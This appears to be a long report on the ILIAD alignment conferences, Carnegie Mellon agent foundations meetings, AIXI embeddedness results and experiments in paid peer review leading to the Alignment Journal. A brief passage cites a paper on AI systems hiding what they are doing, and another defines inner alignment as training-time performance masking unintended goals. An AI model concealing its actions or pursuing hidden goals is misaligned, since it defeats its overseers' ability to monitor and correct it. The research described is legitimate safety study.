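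Eight of the eleven speakers announced for 2024 were also among the sixteen people announced for 2025, so most of them came back or at least agreed to. The new names on ODYSSEY's home page included Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, Daniel Polani, Anders Sandberg and Andrew Critch. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* has a saved copy of that page, but its summary wrongly describes the event as a meeting about defence policy.

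The series did attract some established scientists from outside alignment, which was the hard part of the 2023 plan. The most prominent is Crutchfield, who is on both lists. But the 2024 organisers noted that computational mechanics had already entered AI safety, so Crutchfield's attendance was probably more a result of that connection than a cause of it. The conference itself is more likely to have drawn in DeDeo, though no work with alignment researchers is known to have followed from the visit.

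A drawback of growth is that each participant can talk at length with a smaller share of the others. If each participant has six long conversations a day, each with someone new, they will talk to 30 people over five days. That is nearly everyone at a meeting of 35, fewer than a third of the people at a meeting of 100, and about 15 per cent at a meeting of 200. At a conference of AENEID's planned size, some of the people who would have had the best conversations would never meet.

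### How the programme came together

At a typical unconference, the organisers put up a grid of rooms and times, and anyone can claim a space by writing in a topic. People then go to whatever interests them. If only four people care about a question, they can discuss it in a small room, and if a talk raises a better question, someone can add a session on it for the next day. People at the Berkeley boundaries workshop had to rearrange the day to keep discussing Biehl's talk, but changes like that are a normal part of an unconference.

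ILIAD combined organised sessions with ones that participants proposed and led. Participants could follow all the tracks, one of them or none. Iliad acknowledged that this much freedom might be frightening and promised plenty of organised sessions for anyone who preferred them. Under the 2024 announcement, one applicant offered to make citrus sodas for everybody and wondered about running two panels on the subject.

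The tracks probably mattered most to visitors from other fields. A physicist who comes for a week in August can't tell from a hand-written grid which sessions are worth attending, but will recognise a track named after a branch of physics. One of the three people in the 2023 dialogue had argued that academics come for ideas, not money, and only if the problem looks tractable, interesting and open to methods they already have. Most of the tracks suited such academics well because they were named after mathematical tools rather than alignment problems. This also partly addressed the commenter's fear that particular problems would make everyone think alike, since the tools had little in common.

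In 2025 the organisers let peer review decide part of the programme. Authors whose papers had provisionally passed review would get a featured talk, as at an academic conference. Two of the organisers had asked in 2023 whether the field should become more ordinary, and this change moved their own event a step in that direction.

There is no known count of participant-led sessions for any year. For both ODYSSEY and AENEID, Iliad pointed applicants to the 2024 schedule as a sample, and 2024 had five organised tracks. The "participant-led programming" in the later announcements may therefore have included organised sessions too.

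### What people took home

Wentworth, who had led one of the 2024 tracks, gave the warmest public praise. In December of that year he argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most of the field works on easy problems instead of important ones, like the drunk who looks for his lost keys under the streetlight because the light is there. Suppose that after a few months of research, a newcomer who picked a hard problem correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves into policy, while another who picked an easier problem has modest results to show and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people working on easier problems, whether or not those problems are important.

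Wentworth added that many people glimpse a hard problem, can't see how to start on it, and switch to something easier without quite noticing. The people at ILIAD mostly seemed not to do this, because they could see places to start. Wentworth wanted more venues for such people and thought they should form a community largely separate from the rest of the field.

This praise is weaker evidence about the conference than it looks, because it reflects who attended. Wentworth thought that making headway on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc, and that nothing substitutes for years of technical study. Attendees who could make headway at ILIAD could therefore do so before they arrived. A conference that gathers such people may still be well worth holding, since Wentworth's point was that they want to talk to one another and have few places to do so.

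The post also shows how little the people around ILIAD agreed on what good work is. A later reviewer on LessWrong, who scored it negatively, read most of it as a complaint that the average researcher's taste differs from Wentworth's. The same reviewer noted that ILIAD people were split, with Kosoy liking the post and Gietelink Oldenziel objecting that Wentworth had not made the effort to understand the work he was attacking. A second reviewer admired much of the post but thought people could do great alignment research by following a well-developed curiosity, without aiming directly at "the problem", a view close to the commenter's in 2023. Five days together had not resolved these disagreements about tacit standards.

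Abram Demski's *Research Reflections*, posted in late 2025, contains the best evidence that the series affected anyone's research. Over a decade in AI safety, Demski had seen research partners start with a common project and slowly drift apart. The field has no agreed measure of progress, so people follow their own taste, and partners eventually disagree about something fundamental. In 2025, Demski felt this trend reverse.

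Demski's paper for ODYSSEY grew out of a conversation with Garrabrant that spring at the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon. While writing it over part of the summer, Demski unexpectedly drew on Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, a theory that describes the possible worlds as combinations of independent factors. Demski also used some of Critch's work on boundaries. Demski had long admired Garrabrant's theories from a slight distance and now needed them to finish a calculation.

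Sam Eisenstat wrote *Condensation*, a paper about the nature of concepts, for the same conference. Mathematically, it extends Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, though Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some of the philosophy. Demski had called Wentworth's work interesting for years and came to see it as urgent after reading Eisenstat's paper.

Both papers use random variables but define them differently. Eisenstat used the standard definition, in which a random variable gives a value to each possible outcome. Demski treated a random variable as a way of dividing the outcomes into groups. When someone rolls a die, for example, the variable "even or odd" divides the six outcomes into {2, 4, 6} and {1, 3, 5}, and it is the same variable whether the groups are labeled 0 and 1 or red and blue. Demski came to think that Eisenstat's definition was better and wanted to rewrite the theory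 with it. That might lead to a single framework for describing agents and for explaining why one set of concepts suits a situation better than another.

A researcher who builds one formalism and then comes to prefer a colleague's has changed their mind about how to do the work, which the public record of these meetings rarely shows. ILIAD's contribution is less clear, because Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat had been colleagues at MIRI and still talked regularly. The decisive conversation took place at another meeting, and the papers predate ODYSSEY.

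The conference clearly supplied an occasion to write. Demski had found Eisenstat's thinking about concepts murky for several years, and the paper clarified some of it. Demski had also written a paper for the 2024 conference and considered the new one an advance on it, though still far from satisfactory. Writing the idea down may also have exposed a misunderstanding, as Garrabrant later explained that the original idea was significantly different from the one Demski had developed. Demski remained interested in both ideas.

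Steve Petersen hoped to bring together several theories of abstraction, which was the closest ODYSSEY itself came to a new project. Demski named Eisenstat's, Wentworth's, Petersen's own, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". No known joint paper has come of it yet.

Demski warned that others might not share the sense of convergence, but at least one reader did, having noticed over the previous months that the same mathematical objects kept turning up in different people's work. One of ILIAD's organisers replied that they had started the conference because of a similar feeling that research directions had more in common than people assumed. This agreement is better than the kind the commenter feared in 2023, because it grew out of shared mathematics and left the philosophical disputes open. But it could have some of the same drawbacks. If most of the field comes to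 write in terms of random variables, fewer readers will be able to follow an idea that doesn't fit that language.

Other results are easier to date but are weaker evidence of what the meetings achieved. Nine workshop papers from the first conference appeared in its proceedings. The research group Groundless lists a paper by Matt Farr and colleagues that ILIAD accepted in 2025. The paper connects research on how AI systems might hide what they are doing with some of MIRI's more pessimistic scenarios, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, now teaches it. But Farr and colleagues had already presented an early version as a poster in Tokyo, so their collaboration began before ILIAD reviewed the paper and gave it an outlet.

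No hire is known to have started at an ILIAD conference either. Murfet and Garrabrant, whom the organisers announced for both 2024 and 2025, ended up at Resolution, but Murfet came from Timaeus and Garrabrant from the old MIRI team. Two summers in the same place may have helped the groups get to know each other, though nobody involved is known to have said so.

No public survey of attendees exists for any of the three conferences, and no attendee has published detailed criticism. The lack of criticism shouldn't count as approval, because the people who have written publicly about ILIAD had led a track, written a paper or helped to organise it, and someone who left disappointed had little reason to post about it. A survey in the same week, like MIRI's in 2013, would mostly show whether people had enjoyed themselves. It would be more informative, and easy, to ask attendees a year later whom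 they had first met there and still worked with.

### From five days to three months

The 2024 conference predates Iliad, the organisation that now runs the series. In a hiring notice, Iliad's director of education says the organisation started in May 2025 and has 15 to 20 full-time staff across operations and research (Iliad, 2026). Gietelink Oldenziel is its executive director. Iliad also has an internal research team, incubates research organisations and an academic journal, and has taught since April 2026.

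Iliad runs two teaching programmes. The Iliad Intensive is a four-week course in the theory of alignment, with twenty modules and, by Iliad's account, about six and a half hours of learning a day. About 16 people took it in London in April, 15 in June, and 37 in a shorter version in Berkeley in August. The Iliad Fellowship pays for about three months of research under a mentor. Both programmes grew out of a pilot with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. *PIBBSS research residency 2026* invited academics to spend six weeks developing a research proposal with a mentor, after which Iliad would help them take it to outside funders.

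When it added three more groups of fellows for late 2026, Iliad (2026) said it was expanding so fast because AI timelines are short, so the sooner people enter the field the better. The education director mentioned the AI companies' plans to build a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a few years. Iliad also had enough applicants to expand, since the number per course rose tenfold between April and September.

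This argument supports starting programmes soon and often, but it does not explain why a programme should last for months. *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* adds that three months gives a fellow adequate time to produce substantial research. Together, these points show the limits of a yearly conference. Someone who became interested in alignment in September 2025, just after ODYSSEY, would have had to wait eleven months for the next ILIAD, and would then have had five days. At the pace of the Intensive, five days is about 32 hours of learning, a quarter of the course. That is enough to find out that computational mechanics exists and who works on it, but most people could not learn to use it in that time, let alone learn four other subjects.

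Short timelines can also be a reason not to train people. A fellow who starts in December 2026 will finish in March 2027 with one project done, and will have taken up the time of a mentor who could have been doing research. If superintelligence is about three years away, as Resolution's founders think, the training is worthwhile only if newcomers become useful within months. Iliad can't know yet whether they do, because its first summer fellowship ended only in August. Haste has also caused problems. The education director admitted that the teachers had written almost none of the first course's modules more than two days before teaching them, and that Iliad decided what it wanted from its summer fellows only late in the programme. The praise the director quoted, such as "life changing", came from participants' testimonials in a notice meant to attract staff.

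Iliad kept the conference alongside its longer programmes. According to *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* (2026), the August course would begin at Lighthaven immediately after AENEID, so a newcomer could spend a week meeting people in the field and three more studying the subjects they had discussed. The conferences probably helped with the teaching too. About fifteen people wrote the first curriculum, each on their own specialism, and the education director credited the network that Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years. Some of that network predates ILIAD and goes back at least to the founding of Timaeus.

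The move to longer programmes also changed Iliad's main intended audience. The six-week residency was for academics with research experience and resembled the Reverse MATS idea. The fellowship is for people who could be doing a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, though they don't need the degree. A physics degree with some proof-based mathematics is enough for the course. The conference remains the easiest way for senior researchers in other fields to get involved, because few professors can leave their students for three months.

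Established alignment researchers gain less from the new programmes, except as mentors or teachers. After 2024 they lacked colleagues working in the same building, and an annual conference provides those for only five days a year. Iliad's internal research team comes closer to meeting that need, at least for the people it employs. With 15 to 20 staff, the organisation is already three or four times as large as MIRI was at the end of 2013.

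## The small agent foundations conferences, 2023–2026

Iliad also runs a much smaller conference on agent foundations alone. On 5 December 2025, it opened applications for what it called the third in the series, to be held in March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The second was presumably the March 2025 conference at Carnegie Mellon. In a comment on its announcement, *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU*, someone who planned to attend wrote that "the 2023 conference was great". If that was the first in the series, there was none in 2024.

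That remark is almost all the public evidence about the first conference. No known public record shows where it took place, who ran it or how the organisers chose participants. The series is older than Iliad, which started two months after the 2025 meeting. David Udell, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Matthias Dellago and someone posting as "windows" signed the call for 2026.

### Five days in Pittsburgh

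The 2025 conference ran from 3 to 7 March, with talks, breakout sessions and room for 30 to 40 people. Applicants could propose talks and submit papers, which they remained free to publish elsewhere. The 2026 conference also lasted five days and had about 35 places. Anyone could apply to either conference, but the organisers chose who came. When a local student with nothing to contribute asked whether to apply or just show up, Iliad told them to apply and warned that space was limited. The organisers are not known to have published their criteria, so outsiders can't tell how large the selection effect might be.

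Attendance in 2025 was free and included lunch and dinner, but the organisers could not help with travel or accommodation. A flight and six nights in a hotel can easily cost more than $1,000. People who lived nearby or had a university travel budget, an employer or a flexible grant could manage this. The lack of travel support would mostly have excluded independent researchers between grants, especially those overseas. Visitors who needed a visa also had little time to get one, since applications closed only 36 days before the conference began. Iliad offered need-based help with travel and lodging for ODYSSEY that August. The call for the 2026 meeting in Pittsburgh did not mention support.

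The timing made this rule more awkward. The members of MIRI's agent foundations team had lost their common employer nine months earlier, and a small conference on their subject was one of the few places where they could expect to meet. Abram Demski did get to Pittsburgh, where a conversation with Scott Garrabrant led to Demski's ODYSSEY paper. This is the clearest known effect of any conference in the series on someone's research, though it renewed an old working relationship.

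People who did not attend got very little. Someone who thought they might not be able to attend in 2025 asked whether the organisers would record the sessions, and nobody in the thread replied. Useful material can be lost when talks are not recorded. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue, noted that the field lacked an introduction for academics. A commenter had given roughly that introduction as a talk at an artificial life conference that summer, but did not think anyone had recorded it, and the slides made little sense on their own.

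Invited retreats are even less well documented. The same dialogue mentions people who have run research retreats for newcomers, but the only known accounts by organisers or participants of agent foundations retreats between 2019 and 2026 are MIRI's remarks on its own retreats and AFFINE's description of its seminar.

One participant's list of talks shows part of the 2026 programme. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, gave two talks, one about agents that care about something and one about artificial life and thermodynamics. He and Rosa Cao had spoken on a theme close to that of the first talk at ODYSSEY about six months earlier, so at least one line of work probably continued from the large conference to the small one.

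### Seventeen topics, then six

The 2025 call listed seventeen possible topics and the 2026 call only six. The table matches them roughly by subject.

| Topic in 2026 | Closest topics in 2025 | Main origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Logical and updateless decision theory; causal, evidential and logical decision theory compared; logical counterfactuals | MIRI and LessWrong, building on a debate in philosophy |
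| Learning theory | Infra-Bayesian learning theory; foundations of reasoning under uncertainty | Statistics and computer science; Kosoy and Appel for the infra-Bayesian part |
| Abstractions and world models | Natural abstraction hypothesis; abstraction boundaries; multi-level world models; ontological crises | Mostly Wentworth and others outside MIRI |
| Causality | Logical causality | Statistics, computer science and philosophy |
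| Logical induction | Logical inductors and reflective reasoning | MIRI |
| Bounded optimality | Bounded decision-making and resource-limited reasoning | Academic AI research |
| No close match | Embedded agency; reflective stability and fixed points; inner alignment and mesa-optimization; game theory and multi-agent systems; coordination problems and acausal trade | Mostly MIRI and LessWrong; economics for game theory |

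Many of MIRI's old problems still come up at these conferences. MIRI's workshops covered decision theory and logical uncertainty from 2013 on. Reflective stability, which means that an agent would keep its goals and its way of deciding if it could rewrite itself, is close to the problem of self-trust that Eliezer Yudkowsky brought to the first long workshop. Ontological crises are another old concern. Suppose a system's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and it thinks of diamond as an arrangement of indivisible carbon atoms. If it then learns that atoms have parts, it has to work out what its goal means in the new physics.

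The idea of bounded optimality came from outside these conferences. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that would do best on its particular machine, given limited time and memory, whereas the textbook theory defines the best action for a reasoner with unlimited amounts of both.

The most surprising omission from the 2026 list is embedded agency, MIRI's name for the whole family of problems. The organisers may have left it out because it overlaps with most of the other headings. Inner alignment, which concerns systems that perform well in training while pursuing a goal their designers did not intend, is also missing. Of the topics on the 2025 list, it was the most directly about how engineers train AI systems.

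The 2026 call described the subject as "fundamental, mathematical research into agency", which resembles a division of labour that one commenter proposed under the 2023 dialogue. The commenter thought agent foundations should study how having goals works, how stable goals are, how easily someone can redirect them, and whether a system can optimise strongly but within limits. A neighbouring field would work out what humans want. But both calls listed only what the topics might or would include, so a missing topic was not necessarily unwelcome.

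Neither list contains research problems. The entries are topics such as "causality" and "learning theory", which someone who missed the meeting could not take up and solve. The commenter's questions come closer. One speaker in the dialogue had wanted the field to be broad in its methods and fairly narrow in its leading questions. The 2026 list is broad in its methods but contains no questions. This may not matter much, since the list was meant to show applicants whether they would fit in, and the problems are in the work people presented.

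### An environment that copies

One talk in March 2025 was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. It also stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game, because nothing in the environment can alter its program. MIRI's main introduction to the subject, *Embedded Agency* (2019), calls such agents "dualistic" and uses AIXI as a contrasting example.

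Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, could not find a solid proof of the common claim that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair. The original AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only its percepts (the observations and rewards it receives). Their "joint AIXI" predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both.

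Joint AIXI makes its predictions with the universal distribution, a weighted sum over hypotheses:

> ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

Here x is the history so far, ν₁(x) is the probability the first hypothesis gives to that history, and w₁ is that hypothesis's starting weight. Under some hypotheses, the sequence eventually stops.

Suppose an environment returns whatever bit the agent sends, and there are only two hypotheses. "Copy", which starts with 99 per cent of the weight, treats the actions as fair coin tosses and predicts that each percept will copy the action before it. "Stop", which starts with 1 per cent, predicts that every action will be 1, that the first ten percepts will copy the actions, and that no percept will arrive after the eleventh action.

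Suppose the agent now chooses 1 eleven times. Copy gave these actions a probability of one in 2,048, while Stop gave them a probability of 1. After the eleventh action, Stop has about 95 per cent of the weight, and joint AIXI gives only about a 5 per cent probability to receiving another 1. The original AIXI updates its weights on how well hypotheses predict its percepts, not its actions. Both hypotheses predicted the first ten percepts perfectly, so it still gives a 99 per cent probability to receiving a 1.

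The full universal distribution would recover in this case, because it also includes the hypothesis that every action is 1 and every percept copies it. But for some sequences of actions, which no computer program could generate, it never fully recovers. However many times the environment has copied the action, the distribution's probability for the next copy keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1.

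Wyeth and Hutter also found that normalising the distribution partly fixes the problem. In the example, joint AIXI assigns a probability of about 5 per cent to a 1, zero to a 0 and about 95 per cent to no further percept. Normalising excludes the last possibility and rescales the others, so the probability of a 1 becomes 100 per cent. Normalised joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic, computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes.

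The failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions, whereas an agent of this kind would choose its own and might never produce a bad sequence. Nobody has shown whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter also left open whether the remedy extends to environments with some randomness, though they thought it unlikely. They proved that joint AIXI's predictions can become worse than the original's by more than any constant factor, and conjectured that the reverse can happen too. Someone who was not in Pittsburgh could settle these open problems, and Wyeth invited theoretical computer scientists to try, telling them they did not need to know agent foundations well.

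The conference probably did not start this project. The paper acknowledges a grant from September 2023, and the main theorems follow quickly from prediction results that Hutter published with Tor Lattimore and Vaibhav Gavane in 2011. The paper is dated April 2025, a month after the talk. Audience questions may have improved it, but the acknowledgements list only the grant.

### Where the problem went next

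Wyeth and Hutter thought that MIRI had already found an excellent approach to embeddedness. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random, much as Christiano's 2012 probabilistic logic avoided one by assigning a probability of one half. An AIXI with such an oracle can include agents as complex as itself among its hypotheses. Its beliefs can then have a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns some probability to what is really the case. The approach still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies for an agent that improves itself.

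Wyeth, Hutter, Taylor and Jan Leike took this further in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, which appeared in August 2025. Among other things, they applied reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own future choices as well as about the world. Taylor and Leike had worked on the oracles in 2016, so Wyeth, a newer researcher, was working with two people from the original project. But the paper was already under review by April, which suggests that the four were working together before the March conference.

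That November another group published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which also used reflective oracles, along with the group's own variant of them, to give self-predicting agents a grain of truth. The group had not known about the August paper. It had drawn on Demski and Garrabrant's work, the earlier research on reflective oracles, and 1990s work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. So outsiders took up a problem that MIRI had helped to define, but they found it through published papers rather than the conferences.

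In July 2026 Wyeth helped launch AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI and tries to apply the results to language models. Its announcement lists its funders and fellows but doesn't mention the Carnegie Mellon meetings. The only visible link is that Dellago, who co-wrote the call for the 2026 conference, also lists the AIXI Labs announcement among his posts. He and Wyeth may well have met somewhere else, because AIXI researchers also hold regular online meetings, and Wyeth's posts include an April 2026 notice of the third symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning.

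The new organisation, AIXI Labs, also has to defend its choice of model. It expects increasingly powerful agents that learn over long periods to become more like AIXI, but concedes that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. One critic replied that AIXI maximises reward as an end in itself, whereas engineers use reward to signal the behaviour they want, so AIXI and the engineers are solving different problems.

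Wyeth's priorities have changed since the 2025 talk. In the announcement, Wyeth reported moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research, having become more convinced that superintelligence may arrive soon. Such a change in judgement might show that a meeting had passed on a tacit standard, but the one reason Wyeth singled out was that an earlier view of the limits of language models had led to poor predictions.

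## Peer review in the Proceedings of ILIAD

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and the physicist Jess Riedel started a peer-reviewed publication, the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, for the first ILIAD conference in 2024. They wanted it to serve both academics and the alignment researchers who publish on internet forums, two groups that often think poorly of each other's work. People at a workshop can disagree about what good research is and still have a useful week, but an editor has to accept or reject each paper.

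### What each side complains about

Describing the dispute in April 2025, Iliad said that some academics think alignment researchers rediscover known results, ignore the strongest criticism and think too highly of themselves. Alignment researchers have sometimes given them reason to think this. For example, Cole Wyeth could find no solid proof of a common claim about AIXI.

Some alignment researchers think that academics avoid the hard problems, stick with failed approaches and rarely criticise misleading work in public. They also find academic publishing too slow. Comments on a forum arrive within hours or days, while journal reviewers often take months.

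However, forum readers comment on whatever interests them, and some posts get almost no attention, as Patrick LaVictoire found in 2012. A journal asks particular people to read a paper closely. LaVictoire's later paper on cooperating programs got that kind of reading at MIRI's workshops, but researchers without such a workshop need someone else to arrange a close reading.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel thought researchers' time was the scarcest resource in reviewing, so they wanted reviewers to spend it on papers they understood and cared about. They also believed that an early conference followed by a journal had helped game theory and cybernetics develop, though they offered no evidence.

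### The first issue

The first issue came out in late April 2025 with nine workshop papers, eight months after the conference opened. The editors called the delay "silly" and thought two months should be the maximum. They had never run a review process before, and doing so on top of their main work was a heavy burden.

The organizers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. This gave every paper about two reviewers without anyone having to recruit them. But the conference had five tracks, on subjects as different as causal diagrams and singular learning theory, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. If 25 authors submit one paper each, five in each track, then only 4 of the other 24 authors work on the same subject as any given paper. The chance that both of its reviewers come from other subjects is 20/24 × 19/23, or about 69 per cent.

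Assigning reviewers at random was a poor way to address the academics' complaint about neglected literature, because a reviewer from another subject is unlikely to know that someone published the same theorem ten years ago. Such a reviewer can still tell whether a paper is clear, and perhaps whether a proof holds.

ALMA, a radio telescope observatory in Chile where applicants for observing time review one another's proposals, has had similar trouble. In *Optimizing Proposal Assignments in the Distributed Peer Review System*, Corvillon, Carpenter and Shah tested software meant to better match proposals with reviewers who know the subject. That can work at an observatory with a large and growing number of proposals, but with 25 papers there may be no suitable reviewer among the authors, and the editors then have to look elsewhere.

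The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave up its single yearly deadline for a related reason. Its organisers had to find reviewers for hundreds of papers at once, and ended up assigning whoever was available, even if they were not experts.

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel also found it harder than expected to hold all the papers to a consistent standard. They didn't explain why, but random assignment of reviewers probably contributed. A specialist in learning theory may expect a theorem with every condition stated, while someone in agent foundations may value a promising definition even if nobody has proved anything with it yet. Two equally good papers could get very different reviews, depending on who read them.

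The editors' main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good. They are not known to have published how many papers they rejected.

### A paper's path through the 2025 process

For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, the editors planned a new process for about 25 papers. Authors could submit in any format, even Microsoft Word, so that nobody would waste hours formatting a paper that the editors might reject.

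The editors planned to post each paper publicly during the review and let anyone send them an unsolicited report. A specialist unknown to them might then see the paper and volunteer, which would help with the mismatch between papers and reviewers. But the volunteers could include the author's friends and rivals, and everyone could see which posted papers were never published. The conference home page saved by Longterm Wiki links to the submissions, so the editors did carry out this part of the plan.

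Reviewers would be anonymous at first. This partly addresses the complaint that academics are reluctant to criticise misleading work, because a junior reviewer can be franker with a senior author who doesn't know their identity. But anonymity also protects careless and unfair reviewers, and it may not hold in such a small field. Few people can review a paper on infra-Bayesianism, for example, so its author could often guess who the reviewer was.

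After filing a first report, each reviewer would see the other reports and the author's replies, and they would all discuss the paper in private. The editors hoped this would keep the discussion honest and constructive, without the distractions of a public comment thread. The drawback is that readers can't follow the argument and decide who was right.

To make up for this, one reviewer would write a "reviewer abstract" to appear beside the author's own. Readers of an ordinary journal learn only that a paper passed. With a reviewer abstract, they can see what a reviewer thought of the paper, so they don't have to trust that every paper met the same standard. But the reviewer who writes it does so on behalf of all the reviewers, and may mostly repeat their own first report. The author also has to accept the text, so the reviewer may soften it to avoid a quarrel.

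The editors aimed to finish reviewing within two months. Authors had until 25 June to submit, exactly two months before the conference opened. This schedule dealt with the delay but left reviewers less time to check long proofs.

Finally, the editors would pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually good one, favourable or not, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. They hoped this would make reviewers faster and more thorough. Riedel later helped to found a successor, the Alignment Journal, which put the cost at about $850 per paper, based on 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each and one abstract. At that rate, 25 papers would cost about $21,000. The journal estimated that a typical research paper in the United States costs at least $50,000 to produce, far more than its reviews would. But because the editor decides which reviews earn the higher rate, payment also gives reviewers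 a reason to please the editor, and in a small field the two will often know each other.

### What happened in 2025

In April 2026 the Alignment Journal gave a partial account of the new process. Reviewers had sent their first reports promptly but were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The prospect of payment may have helped with the first reports, but the journal acknowledged that the conference deadline could explain the promptness equally well. Its editors had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the reviewer abstracts, but this hardly happened. At least seven months after the conference, the editors had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

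The editors do not appear to have published how many papers they received or accepted in 2025, or how long decisions took, so it is unclear whether they met the two-month target. There is no sign of an issue for the 2026 conference.

### What the reviewers wrote

The journal published three of the reviewer abstracts as examples. Daniel Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track in 2024, wrote the one about *Communication & Trust*, the paper that grew out of Abram Demski's conversation with Scott Garrabrant in Pittsburgh.

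Demski's paper is about updateless decision theory. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs you $100, so an agent that reconsiders after every observation would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would do well to rewrite itself, if it could, as one that pays. An updateless agent chooses the best overall plan in advance and sticks to it, so in this case it has no reason to rewrite itself.

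Demski looked for general conditions under which this is true. Such a result needs a definition of a fair problem, because otherwise a problem could include a million-dollar fine for every updateless agent, whatever it chose. Herrmann thought this definition might be the paper's more important contribution, because researchers who agreed on one could compare decision theories without assuming the answer.

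In the author's abstract, Demski called earlier proofs unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions. Herrmann warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise each other as copies and coordinate. Demski's framework also does not distinguish between two copies that see different colours and one agent that might see either. This suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so the paper is of limited use for choosing between them. Herrmann also told readers not to expect surprising mathematics.

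The editors had told reviewers to describe a paper's shortcomings instead of just calling it weak, and to avoid overall verdicts. Herrmann followed the first instruction closely but ended by recommending the paper to people interested in the subject.

In another paper, John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked when a very wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs for different inputs. For this to happen, the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each unit applies to its input, has to average zero over normally distributed inputs. The widely used ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, averages about 0.40. After one layer of ReLU units, the signals from two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32. Subtracting 0.40 from each unit's output removes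 this correlation.

Dunbar and Aaronson proposed networks of this kind as a test case for a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In their version, if a network has a very unlikely property, such as never giving an all-negative output, its structure must contain a concise explanation. The anonymous reviewer called the result about activation functions a fairly straightforward extension of earlier work, though a useful one. The authors' abstract doesn't mention this, and a randomly chosen reviewer would probably not have known it. Academics accuse alignment researchers of leaving out this kind of information.

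In the third example, Rif Saurous reviewed Aryeh Brill's mathematical model of how an AI system's abilities depend on its size. Saurous pointed out that the paper did not explain its most important finding, the sudden appearance of general abilities above a certain size.

The journal chose these examples to show the value of reviewer abstracts, so they are probably better than average. They also cover only accepted papers. A researcher who wants to know what standard a paper must meet would learn more from an explanation of why the editors rejected one.

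### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October 2026 that the new journal was open for submissions. Riedel manages it with Dan MacKinlay, formerly of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Its eight senior editors, including Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, control the scholarly decisions. Aaronson, Paul Christiano and Marcus Hutter are among its seven advisers. For now the journal belongs legally to Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of the PIBBSS fellowship and Iliad, but it is expected to become independent. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for its first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support.

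The ILIAD conferences arguably deserve some credit for the journal. Its founders tried paid reviews and reviewer abstracts at ODYSSEY and kept both, though they now call the abstracts "review summaries". Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel were already considering a journal in April 2025 and might have started one without the conferences, but they would have had to learn about random assignment and slow reviewing some other way.

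| | Proceedings, 2024 | Proceedings, 2025 | Alignment Journal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Other authors, chosen at random | People the editors recruit, and volunteers | People the editors recruit, including some who nominate themselves |
| Pay per review | None reported | $200 or $400 | Roughly $500 to $2,000 in the April plan |
| Time to publication | Eight months | Two months or less intended | About one month as a long-term goal |
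| What readers see of the review | Nothing reported | Reviewer abstract | Review summary |

One pay scale the editors suggested in April starts at $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. It adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn 2 × $500 + $200 + $300, or $1,500. The editors expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, three and a half times as much as at ODYSSEY, although they did not yet know whether the smaller payments at ODYSSEY had helped. They promised to change or drop the payments if they did harm. They could learn more about the effect of the speed bonus by offering it to half of the reviewers, chosen at random.

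Some reviewers cannot accept the money, including most government researchers and foreign students on education visas, though they may be able to direct it to a charity. Other fields are trying paid review too. According to The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, the journal *Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per manuscript and requires them to meet a deadline.

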